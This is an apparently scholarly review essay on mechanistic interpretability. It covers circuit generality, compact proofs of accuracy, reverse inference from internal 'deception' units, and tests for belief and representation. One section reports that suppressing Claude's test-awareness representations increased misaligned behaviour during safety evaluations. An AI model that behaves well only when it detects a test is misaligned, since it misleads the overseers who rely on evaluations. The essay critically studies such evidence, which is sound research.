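Small changes in a task's format can also show that a circuit explains behaviour on only a limited range of inputs. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), an essay in AI Frontiers, describes a 2023 DeepMind study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. The researchers spent months finding the components involved in one task, but those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. A LessWrong post, *automated circuit interpretation via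 probe prompting*, swapped the places named in prompts about capital cities and found signs that early and late layers differ in what carries over to the new prompts. This is weak evidence because the post covers only two circuits.

An explanation may apply more widely if it describes the algorithm rather than the components. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work in which algorithms stayed fairly consistent over training and across model sizes, even when different components carried them out. They suggest varying the conditions to find the level at which an explanation remains stable.

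### Names that come from the researcher

Much of the apparent meaning of a circuit diagram comes from the labels in its boxes. Lindsey and colleagues describe their labels as "very rough interpretations" that miss a lot of detail. One of the "Texas" units in the Dallas example responds to text about law and government in Texas. The legal connection doesn't matter for naming Austin, so the short label does no harm there. But someone who relied on the label might expect the unit to respond to any mention of Texas, and would overlook it when studying how the model handles legal questions.

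The examples researchers look at can also mislead them. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2021 study that collected the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model. The sentences showed a convincing pattern, but in a different collection of text, other kinds of sentence activated the neuron most.

Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, object more generally that people have to impose abstractions to make a model understandable, and that these abstractions can then look like the model's own concepts. They contrast this with a scoring rule that an urgent-care clinic might use for patients with chest pain. An abnormal heart trace and a raised level of the protein troponin add 1 point each, being over 65 adds 0.5, and a clear cause outside the heart subtracts 1. Patients with at least 2 points see a cardiologist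 the same day. Nobody can mislabel the parts of this rule, because they are the same categories that staff use.

A label on a network's component is always a hypothesis, as the objection says, but researchers can test what it predicts, so labels are not all equally arbitrary. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of their interventions, and replacing "Texas" with "California" had the predicted effect. Such tests can also show where a label no longer fits. When they substituted places that are not US states, they had to make the new activity stronger to change the answer, which suggests that the mechanism is partly specific to states. Pafla and colleagues are mainly concerned with what helps people who use a system in their work, but a label that would be useless to a nurse may still help a researcher predict the result of an experiment.

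Researchers make some choices before they name any units. Sparse autoencoders are another method for splitting activations into units. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that when researchers train them several times on the same model, the individual units may differ between runs while the subspaces they occupy remain similar. If so, a name for one unit partly describes a particular training run of the autoencoder.

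### Turning a circuit into a guarantee

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) dealt with several of these gaps at once for a very small network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, they used their understanding of the network's weights to prove a lower bound on its accuracy.

Researchers trained 151 networks to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has a single attention head and no MLPs, and on average the networks were right 99.92% of the time. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. On average, it gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number that is one smaller. For the input 9, 9, 10, 9, the 10 therefore gets about 53% of the attention and the three 9s together get 47%. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

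Each proof has two parts. One is a program that calculates a figure b from a network's weights. The other is a mathematical argument that, for any network of this design,

b ≤ the network's true accuracy.

The length of the proof is roughly the amount of computation the program needs. A wrong interpretation can produce a weak guarantee, such as "at least 0%", but not a false one, because the argument holds for every network of the design. Ordinary faithfulness scores don't protect against false conclusions in this way.

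Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing the proof. Three of them show the pattern:

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the network's inside | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The separate paths through the network, and the fact that order hardly matters | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also what the head attends to and copies | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |

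The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. The cubic proof needs only inputs with at most three different numbers. For example, the structure of the attention head guarantees that the network is right on the input 20, 50, 31, 8 if it is right on every simpler input with the same largest number and the same last number, such as 20, 50, 20, 8 and 31, 50, 31, 8. The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than the brute-force proof.

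The sub-cubic proofs save more computation by using the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. They treat all numbers well below the largest as one case and assume that the most damaging of them is present. Gross and colleagues call this *pessimal ablation*. It gives the unexplained parts of a network the most harmful value instead of the typical value used in mean ablation.

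The guarantee gets weaker because the worst cases for different parts may never occur together. Suppose two parts of a network depend on the same number y. When y is 1, they add 10 and 0 to the right answer's score, and when y is 2, they add 0 and 10. The total is always 10, but a proof that uses the worst case for each part separately guarantees only 0 + 0 = 0. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by including the average effect of y on the second part in the calculation for the first. In the example, this restores the full 10. In the sub-cubic proof, it raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

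The same problem makes small unexplained errors add up. The head's attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and almost all of the result follows one simple pattern, about 620 times stronger than the next, in which larger numbers get higher scores. But when Gross and colleagues simplified the matrices one by one and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the estimated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. Suppose that 100 components each have an error of 1 in an unknown direction. If the directions are random, most of the errors cancel and the total is typically about 10, but a proof has to allow for 100 unless someone can show why they cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for the cancellation, and they suggest that researchers might have to settle for guarantees about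 typical cases.

For this task, the guarantee covers every possible input and doesn't depend on anyone's labels. Anything the interpretation leaves out weakens the guarantee. But the tightest guarantee comes from the brute-force proof, which explains nothing, much like Putnam's calculation of every particle in the peg. A tight guarantee is therefore evidence of understanding only if the proof is also short. Some of the results support this link between proofs and understanding. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantees were tighter for networks whose attention scores were closer to the single simple pattern.

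*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test for any causal-mechanistic explanation, regardless of how researchers found the explanation, because the method rewards both accuracy and simplicity. It cites later work on the method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). Extending the test to language models would be much harder. The networks Gross and colleagues studied in 2024 had one layer and no MLPs, and they concede that their proofs gave no qualitatively new insight into those networks.

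### Does bottom-up explanation suit complex systems?

Hendrycks and Hiscott think that these difficulties result from a mistaken choice of level. They classify AI models as complex systems, which have huge numbers of weakly connected parts and properties that appear only at a certain scale. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, they note, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. Their argument about compression is more specific:

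1. Researchers want an explanation of a model whose weights take up terabytes, and they want it to be short enough for a person to grasp.
2. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model itself could probably be far simpler and more efficient.
3. Much of a model's complexity deals with edge cases that no simple rule gets right.
4. So a short explanation will leave out edge cases, which are often where the risks are.

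Some evidence from within the field supports them. Lindsey and colleagues call complexity their most consistent finding, and say that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully. The shorter compact proofs also gave weaker guarantees.

But step 2 concerns an explanation of the entire model, whereas researchers usually explain one behaviour at a time. Explaining in a paragraph how GPT-2 small picks the recipient of a gift doesn't imply that a paragraph could replace the model. Step 4 also applies to the top-down methods that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend instead. One of these, representation engineering, finds and alters patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty. A general pattern of this kind also leaves out edge cases.

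*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* replies to the charge that the field is reductionist. Mechanisms contain other mechanisms. A biologist can treat a neuron's firing as a simple activity of one part, or ask how it works and answer in terms of ion channels. The lower-level description is neither more mechanistic nor more real. Which level matters most depends on whether the aim is to control outputs, understand generalisation or detect deception. The paper applies this to the puzzle that tools such as sparse autoencoders divide a model's activity into more or fewer units depending on the experimenter's settings. Many researchers treat this as a failure to find the true division. If there is no single true division, they should judge each one by how well it supports prediction and intervention.

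If representation engineers can change a model's behaviour by altering a pattern across thousands of neurons, that pattern can be a component of a mechanism like any other. This is a good answer to the charge of reductionism, but Hendrycks and Hiscott could accept it and still say that researchers have spent too much effort on the lower levels. Their case for that rests largely on evidence from the field's record, which a philosophical point about levels can't rebut. In one of their examples, sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

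Lindsey and colleagues defend bottom-up work on practical grounds. They say simpler tools may be enough to test a hypothesis about a mechanism, but they expect that thinking of the right hypothesis will often be the hardest part. They had assumed that Claude chose its rhymes only when it reached the end of a line, and discovered the earlier "rabbit" units by tracing the graph. They believe their cases revealed mechanisms they wouldn't have guessed, though they admit that this is a subjective judgement and that they didn't record their predictions beforehand.

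Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, agree with Hendrycks and Hiscott that piecemeal explanations are not enough but, unlike them, think that mechanistic interpretability can explain how a trained system works as a whole. They argue that safety requires such an explanation, because testing can't cover every input and explanations of single outputs don't reveal how the system will respond to new ones. They call this kind of explanation "holistic" and distinguish it from what the literature calls a "global" explanation. A plot of how one input property affects a model's outputs on average is global, since it concerns the whole model, but it doesn't show how the parts work together. Kästner and Crook see no conflict between seeking holistic explanations and using reductionist methods.

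One example is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary testing had not predicted this, and a method that highlights the label as the important part of the image doesn't explain why CLIP relies on it. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and to predict in other cases.

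The example supports mechanistic interpretability better than it supports the demand for a complete account. Researchers could explain CLIP's mistake with one kind of neuron, without describing the network's entire organisation, because that kind of neuron had a clear role and affected many different images. However, this worked after someone had noticed the problem. To rule out unknown failures, researchers would need something closer to the complete account that Kästner and Crook ask for, and so far they have come near to that only for networks as small as the one that picks the largest of four numbers.

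## From circuits to claims about belief, understanding and deception

Some of the failures that people most want to rule out have psychological names, such as deception. A description of a circuit mentions activations, weights and logits but never lies or intentions, so anyone who concludes from it that a model is deceiving a user has to get the psychological term from somewhere else. Usually it comes from a label that researchers gave to an internal unit:

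1. In earlier experiments, unit F was active when the model gave deceptive answers.
2. F is active now.
3. So the model is deceiving the user now.

### Reverse inference

The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack criticised this pattern of reasoning in brain imaging in 2006, calling it "reverse inference". Suppose scans show that the amygdala, a region deep in the brain, becomes more active when people see frightening pictures. It doesn't follow that someone with an active amygdala is afraid, because the region also responds to other things, including pleasant ones. Likewise, both premises about F can be true while the model is being honest.

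By Bayes' theorem,

odds of deception when F is active = odds of deception beforehand × (how often F is active in deceptive answers ÷ how often F is active in honest answers).

The premises give no information about honest answers. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a model deceives in 20 of every 1,000 answers and that F is active in 18 of those 20. The probability of deception when F is active then depends on the other 980 answers:

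| How often F is active in honest answers | Honest answers with F active | Probability of deception when F is active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98 | 16% |
| 1% | 9.8 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 0.98 | 95% |

How often a unit's activation correctly indicates deception also depends on the base rate of deception. For a unit with the 10% rate from the top row, the figure would be 90% in a laboratory dataset where half of the answers are deceptive, but 16% in ordinary use, where deception is rare.

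Deciding which honest answers to count is also hard. F might be active when the model summarises a spy novel, explains the law on fraud or warns someone about a scam. If researchers measure how often F is active on recipes and weather reports, they will get a much lower rate than on the texts that matter. If the deceptive answers come from cases where researchers told the model to lie, the result may not apply to deception that nobody asked for.

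### When does a unit represent something?

If F responds both to lies and to stories about lies, it is unclear which it represents. If a unit represents whatever activates it, then F represents "lie or story about a lie" and can never be wrong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), any theory of representation has to explain how an internal state can have a definite content even though errors also cause it. Appealing to information doesn't settle this. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that, on one influential account, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it *is* so, which means it cannot carry false information.

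Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns the problem into three criteria that researchers can test. Let D be a task, meaning a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. Let h(s) be a network's activations at some point when it processes input s, and let h(D) be the pattern of these activations across the whole task. Then h(D) represents a property Z of the inputs if it meets three conditions:

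- *Information*: h(D) carries information about Z.
- *Use*: the system uses this information to perform D.
- *Misrepresentation*: h(s) could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z for some input s.

Harding offers these as building blocks for different theories of representation rather than as a strict definition. To test for information, a researcher trains a probe to predict Z from the activations and checks it on new inputs. To test for use, the researcher changes the activations so that all plausible probes become less certain about Z, while probes for other properties give nearly the same predictions as before. The output should then get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If removing information about whether the subject is singular makes the two equally likely, the model was using that information.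 If the model switches to "was" instead, the researcher has disturbed something else.

The test for misrepresentation starts with an error by the model. In Harding's hypothetical example, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and one hypothesis is that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, moving the activations towards "noun" should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

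The best-known candidate for a representation in a language model is a unit for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the evidence, which supports the information criterion well. The unit responds to phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF", to descriptions in other languages and to pictures. Other San Francisco landmarks may activate it weakly, but it reaches its strongest activation only when the bridge is present.

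The evidence that Claude uses this information is weaker. When the researchers fixed the unit at ten times its normal maximum, Claude kept bringing conversations back to the bridge, and when asked about its physical form, it said that it *was* the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the system actively exploits the unit to generate its output. By Harding's standard, the experiment does not establish this, because it shows what the unit can do at a level it never normally reaches. A better test would remove the information and check whether Claude gets worse at questions about this bridge but not at questions about other bridges.

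Claude's statement "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" doesn't establish misrepresentation either, since the experimenters caused the error. It would be more convincing if the unit became active without intervention on a description of Lisbon's red suspension bridge, Claude answered as if the bridge were in San Francisco, and lowering the unit's activity corrected the answer. Beckmann and Queloz also cite the argument that training gives internal states functions by selecting for their effects, so activity on the wrong input counts as an error. This could solve Fodor's problem, but only if researchers can work out which function training gave the unit.

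*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's criteria make every claim about representation relative to a task, which makes the claims less general. It also rejects the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that a misrepresentation doesn't explain anything by itself.

Harding limits the criteria to "subpersonal" representations, in which a component of the system represents properties of an input. So even if F met all three criteria for the property "this text contains a lie", that would show only that part of the model represents lies, which a model also needs to do to catch someone else's lie.

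### From concepts to attitudes

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that identifying concepts is not enough. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", so researchers need to know which proposition it represents. They also need to know the model's attitude to that proposition. A model that represents the proposition that a war has started may believe it, want it to be true, or suppose it for the sake of argument.

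Chalmers calls the search for such attitudes "propositional interpretability". Its long-term goal is a "thought logging" system that would record a model's most relevant beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. It couldn't rely on activations alone, because beliefs can be inactive. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, and Chalmers suggests that a network's inactive beliefs would be in its weights.

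On a common definition, deceiving people means trying to make them believe something one takes to be false, so calling a model deceptive attributes a belief and an aim to it. Finding a unit labelled "deception" in the model does not establish that it has either.

Chalmers avoids settling whether AI systems have minds by allowing "generalised" attitudes, which even a thermostat can have. A thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of 70. This makes attitudes easier to attribute, but less follows from them. If we learn that a model has, in this sense, the goal of misleading a user, we still don't know whether it would pursue that goal in another conversation or find a new way to reach it when blocked.

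The project has a precedent in 1970s philosophy. David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked how to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Donald Davidson tried to do the same from behaviour alone. Researchers studying neural networks are in the position Lewis imagined, because they can record everything, but they still need rules for getting from the physical facts to beliefs and desires.

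Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose such rules for belief. An internal state should usually be true where we would expect the model to be right (*accuracy*), fit with the model's other beliefs (*coherence*), work the same way across subjects (*uniformity*) and guide what the model does (*use*). Accuracy corresponds to Harding's information criterion, and the two versions of use are similar. Coherence and uniformity generally have no counterpart for linguistic properties, because nouns don't have to be consistent with each other the way beliefs do.

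These standards have exposed failures. One early probe for truth, trained on affirmative statements, did not work on negated ones, so it had not found a general representation of truth. Later researchers reported a direction that separates true from false statements more generally, and others concluded that models use two directions, one of which depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negative.

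### Why understanding needs a theory of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz apply the same kind of reasoning to understanding. They argue that the findings of mechanistic interpretability make it hard to maintain that language models only match surface statistics, roughly by counting which words tend to follow which. In their view, the findings do this only when combined with a theory of what understanding is. They adopt the theory, widely supported among philosophers of knowledge, that understanding something means grasping how its parts or instances are connected.

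They distinguish three kinds of understanding, each with its own type of mechanism. A model has *conceptual* understanding when one internal representation unites many appearances of the same thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge unit does. It has *state-of-the-world* understanding when it links such representations into facts, for example that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes. *Principled* understanding requires a compact circuit that captures the rule behind many facts. The clock algorithm for addition is an example, because a single procedure replaces a lookup table with 3,481 entries.

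Their evidence includes "grokking", in which a network seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples, then suddenly begins to solve new ones. The network usually becomes simpler at the same time. This is hard to explain if training only produces larger collections of memorised patterns.

The argument holds if its theory of understanding is correct. The experiments support the claim that some models contain structures that connect facts, and the theory equates understanding with grasping connections. The theory serves as a bridge law, and no experiment on a network can establish it. Someone who thinks that understanding requires conscious experience can accept every finding and still reject the conclusion. Beckmann and Queloz partly allow for this by calling the Golden Gate Bridge unit a "functional analogue" of conceptual understanding.

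They also find that memorised fragments and crude rules of thumb coexist with the more sophisticated mechanisms in the same model, so they prefer to ask which mechanism handles a particular task rather than whether language models understand in general. This is a better question, since a model could use a general rule for one sum and a remembered answer for another.

### Behaviour across realistic contexts

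Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that internal methods are too fragile to support psychological claims. They criticise a common procedure in which researchers list the typical functions of belief, desire and intention, look for an internal state that has exactly one of these sets of functions, and conclude that the model has the corresponding attitude.

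Their main objection is that other attitudes may have the same functions as belief. For the purposes of a trial, a lawyer can accept that her client is innocent without believing it. Acceptance, like belief, guides action, applies across subjects and has to be fairly consistent. Philosophers tell the two apart by varying the situation, because belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, whereas acceptance changes with the practical stakes. A probe trained to separate true sentences from false ones can't detect this difference.

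Friedman and Duede make a similar point about intention. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, a rhyme it doesn't choose can still influence the line. Iwan Williams has argued that this counts against calling Claude's internal plan an intention, because intentions involve commitment. Friedman and Duede reply that people also plan with a plan B in mind, and that plan B affects how they carry out plan A. We can't tell which description is right by looking at the units in isolation.

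Friedman and Duede recommend starting with behaviour across many realistic conversations. Researchers can vary the model's training or standing instructions, the type of prompt, the tools available and how much of the earlier conversation the model can see. The tests should be "severe", the philosopher Deborah Mayo's term for tests that a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. Their example is a 2025 study by Geng and colleagues, in which models answered questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and chose between single-use and reusable utensils. After the models had debated the subject or read about it, both their stated views and their choices had shifted significantly. Friedman and Duede note that one can report this result without deciding whether the models have beliefs.

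The objection about acceptance is a good one against a probe tested in a single setting. But it is a better reason to vary the context than to prefer behaviour to internal evidence, because researchers can also record activations while they vary the stakes. Friedman and Duede say that designing the data for this would be a research task in itself, which is a practical difficulty. Behaviour is ambiguous in the same way, since a model that asserts something in every conversation may believe it or may only have learned to say it. They also briefly mention the problem that a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it.

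### When the model registers a test

For the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card (2025), the safety report published with the model, Anthropic researchers suppressed internal representations associated with being tested and then repeated behavioural tests for misaligned conduct. Some of these interventions made misaligned behaviour more common. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports a similar result. Representations of the words "fake" and "fictional" were sometimes active during evaluations, and ablating them could bring out malicious tendencies that the model had not otherwise shown.

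The researchers changed activity along certain internal directions and measured how the model behaved. Any claim about what the model knew or wanted is a further inference. The most modest inference is that good behaviour in these tests depended partly on a representation that ordinary use might not activate. If so, a good score may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere. One can draw this conclusion without claiming that the model *believes* it is in a test.

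The "fake" direction may also make Claude suspicious of things like forged emails, so that suppressing it would make the model less cautious in general and easier to lead into bad behaviour. This would explain the results without the stronger claim that the model recognised the test and hid its real aims. Harding's requirement that an intervention leave other properties alone applies here. Researchers could check whether suppressing the direction makes Claude worse at spotting forgeries, and whether random changes of the same size affect its conduct similarly.

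Another check would be to write scenarios realistic enough that the representations stay inactive without intervention. If the model still behaves well, the worry about the original test becomes less serious. This check would combine Friedman and Duede's demand for realistic contexts with an internal measure of whether a context is realistic *for the model*, which people can't judge reliably from the text alone.

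### The theory that may be missing

In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly thinks disputes like these persist because we lack an adequate theory of language models at Marr's algorithmic level. Calling a model a "pattern matcher" is like describing a river as gravity acting on water. The description is correct about what shaped the system but doesn't explain the system's structure.

Kelly examines three accounts of what a language model is. The first treats it as a predictor of sequences, which describes the training objective but not the internal organisation that results. The second treats it as a collection of circuits, which explains particular behaviours but not how the circuits combine into a whole. The third describes it in cognitive terms, such as reasoning and planning, but does not easily explain why an ability disappears when someone rewords the task.

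He says an adequate theory would explain why predicting text produces such rich representations, how local mechanisms combine into general behaviour, under what conditions a representation affects the output, and why some abilities appear suddenly during training. He proposes that language models are systems of "representational compression", which preserve the conceptual structure of language in a more compact form. He admits that this proposal only partly meets the requirements and does little to explain why abilities appear suddenly.

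The gap exists for whole models but is smaller for single behaviours. The clock algorithm and the three-step procedure for indirect objects are both algorithmic descriptions that researchers have tested. Compression also leaves the psychological questions open. Kelly relies on Ashby's law, the principle from cybernetics that a system needs as much internal variety as the environment it has to deal with. This gives a reason to expect rich internal structure, but not to expect that any of it amounts to belief or intention. Of his requirements, the one about when a representation affects the output is the most relevant to reverse inference, and researchers have begun to address it experimentally.

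### A workspace in Claude?

Gurnee and colleagues studied which of a model's representations it can put into words. Their main method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to the activations in a given layer would affect the model's tendency to produce a particular token, either immediately or later. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts:

J for a layer = average of (change in the final vector ÷ small change in the vector at that layer).

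Combining J with the model's usual conversion to logits gives one direction in each layer for every vocabulary token. The researchers can then list the tokens whose directions are most active at any point. They use the term "J-space" for the activations that can be built from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

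To test whether the model uses these directions, they swapped the activity of two words and left everything else unchanged. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and "spider" is active in the middle layers although the word never appears. Swapping "spider" with "ant" changed the answer to "6". Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

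This doesn't yet show that the J-space is special, because other parts of the representation of "spider" might work equally well. The researchers therefore found the representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply it. They then split it into two parts and swapped each part separately on 90 questions:

| What they swapped | Share of the representation's variance | Answer changed as predicted |
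|---|---|---|
| The part inside the J-space | roughly 10–15% | 61% |
| The part outside it | the rest | 28% |
| The part outside it, with the concept's J-space activity held at its normal value | the rest | 6% |

A small part of the representation accounts for most of this kind of reasoning, and much of the remainder's effect passes through that part.

Another experiment shows that a word can be active in a model without the model relying on it for the task at hand, so inferring a psychological state from a list of active words is risky. The model read a passage in Spanish and did one of four tasks. "Spanish" was active about equally often in all four. Swapping it for "French" made the model name the wrong language, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But the model still continued the passage in fluent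 Spanish and noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence.

So if "deception" appears in such a list, it may have no effect on the answer. The result also supports Harding against the complaint about generality, because the "Spanish" direction meets the use criterion for naming the language but not for continuing the passage, and a single verdict for all tasks would hide this difference.

The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which information becomes consciously accessible when many specialised processes can read it from a shared store. Gurnee and colleagues list five properties of consciously accessible information: people can report it, control it deliberately, reason with it and use it flexibly, and it makes up only a small part of what the brain processes. They find all five in the J-space, though the models' control is imperfect. For example, models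 told to ignore a concept while copying out a text represented it more than when nobody had mentioned it.

Reportability is partly built into the method, as the researchers acknowledge, since the lens selects directions by their effect on the words the model outputs. The other properties could have been absent, so finding them is better evidence. The evidence for flexible use is mixed. When the researchers swapped countries, months, animals or numbers in prompts with different questions about them, 76 of 192 swaps produced the right new answer, or 101 when they doubled the strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The lens may miss some relevant representations because it finds only those that correspond to single tokens.

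Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has subjective experience, and they don't claim that it has the full architecture of the brain's workspace, which involves separate processors and signals that loop back. Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of the brain's workspace. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write that the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions, while they discussed it with one of the researchers.

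Inferring experience from these five properties requires knowing how often they occur without it, which nobody knows. A spreadsheet cell has simple versions of several of them, since it can be displayed on request, changed at will and read by many formulas, but few people would call it conscious. The inference to belief is also incomplete because, as Chalmers argues, a list of active words doesn't specify a proposition, let alone an attitude to it. When "secretly" and "trick" were active in a model trained to write malicious code, the researchers already knew what they had trained it to do. In an unfamiliar model, the same words would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't establish deception, since they might also be active when the model processes text about someone else's trick.

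Gurnee and colleagues also predicted from their account that if silent reasoning uses representations of what the model might say, then training what it would say should change how it reasons. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved in conversations where nobody interrupted, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" became active in those conversations, and ablating the new representations largely undid the improvement. This is stronger evidence than a label, because the researchers predicted a change in behaviour and the ablation linked that change to particular representations. To find out whether the model now values honesty, researchers would still have to see what it does when honesty conflicts with its other goals.

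## The conditions under which one level supports or constrains another

The experiment that trained Claude to state ethical principles is persuasive mainly because the researchers predicted a change in behaviour before they looked for it. Prediction is one of several conditions that a finding at one level has to meet before it supports a claim at another. A simpler case makes it easier to check them all: the claim that GPT-2 small names the indirect object because certain heads copy the name that isn't repeated. Such a claim needs:

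1. *A fixed explanandum and contrast.* It states exactly which fact about behaviour it explains, and what that fact is contrasted with.
2. *A stated range.* It specifies the inputs and interventions for which it holds.
3. *A restricted map.* Researchers decide which activations may count as which high-level values before they test the match.
4. *Conditional irrelevance.* Once the high-level variables have their values, any remaining differences in the activations make no difference to the explanandum.
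5. *Stability.* It holds across the stages of training, random seeds and model sizes it covers.
6. *A new prediction.* It correctly predicts a result that nobody used to find the circuit.

These conditions come from separate debates in philosophy and machine learning. Together they are stricter than the requirements for an explanation to count as mechanistic. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi give four such requirements in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The explanation must be model-level, meaning it concerns the network's output probabilities and not what a larger system does with sampling methods or tools. It must be ontic, meaning it refers to real things in the model. It must also be causal-mechanistic, with an unbroken chain from cause to effect, and falsifiable.

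The copying claim refers to real heads and makes testable predictions. By itself, it doesn't explain how the heads find the right name, which leaves a gap in the causal chain. The full account of the 26 heads fills most of that gap. But an explanation could meet all four criteria and still be true only of sentences from 15 templates.

### Mary rather than what?

"GPT-2 small names the indirect object" can mean that the model assigns a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John", or that it assigns a higher probability to "Mary" than to words such as "the" or "her". Copying explains the second difference better than the first. A name mover head that attended to "John" would copy "John", so the first difference also depends on the S-inhibition heads, which steer attention away from "John". Wang and colleagues tested their circuit against the difference between the two names, so an explanation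 of what they measured has to include the S-inhibition heads as well as the copying.

Zhang shows why the contrast matters with an example from labour economics. Economists may want to know how a higher minimum wage changes inequality among low earners. Someone could explain what every worker earns without answering this, because the question compares the whole wage distribution under two policies. A lower-level account replaces the economists' explanation only if it preserves that comparison.

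Researchers can test whether a claim meets this condition by writing down the measure in advance and then checking whether the conclusion holds under a different one. Sometimes it doesn't. For example, OLMoE's S-inhibition heads mattered much more for the logit difference than for the top prediction.

### Which evidence supports which claim?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, recommend matching claims to a hierarchy of evidence devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Observations show what occurs together. Interventions show what changes when someone changes something else. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence of one kind doesn't justify claims of a kind higher in the hierarchy. Their main example is a model that refuses harmful requests, but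 the hierarchy applies equally to the copying claim:

| Kind of evidence | Example | What it justifies | What it doesn't justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | The name movers attend to "Mary" when the model prefers "Mary" | Their attention predicts the answer | Their attention affects the answer |
| Intervention | Replacing the name movers' outputs lowers the average logit difference | Changing these heads changes the average on the tested sentences | These heads are the only route to the answer, or matter on other kinds of sentence |
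| Counterfactual | On one sentence, the model would have preferred "John" if the name movers had not copied "Mary" | The copying was necessary on that run | The copying is necessary on other sentences |

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, for example when researchers reported an activation-patching result as "the circuit" for a behaviour. The figure is only a rough guide, because Joshi and colleagues judged the strength of each claim largely by its verb, and readers interpret words like "encodes" differently.

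Joshi and colleagues also say that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for claims about a network's components. A doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it, but anyone can run GPT-2 small twice on the same sentence and change an attention head in the second run. For networks, most of the difficulty is in deciding what else to hold fixed, because the result may depend on whether the backup heads can respond to the change. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that a claim about necessity has to specify what is held fixed.

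The research question, not the results, should determine the range of inputs. Zhang says that the range does not include every conceivable background, and that it should not be narrowed afterwards to the cases observed. In the original test sentences, only the giver's name occurred twice, and GPT-2 small makes many more errors when the recipient's name also occurs twice. A researcher who excludes those sentences because of the errors is making a narrower claim and should state that.

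The claim also has to state which interventions it covers, because the circuit's faithfulness depends heavily on the choice of replacement activations. Joshi and colleagues also endorse patching in both directions. Putting a component's normal activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is enough to restore the answer, and putting its corrupted activation into a normal run tests whether the answer depends on that component.

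### Restricting the map before the test

Researchers can match almost any algorithm to a network that does the task if the alignment map is flexible enough. A good match is therefore evidence only if they restricted the map beforehand.

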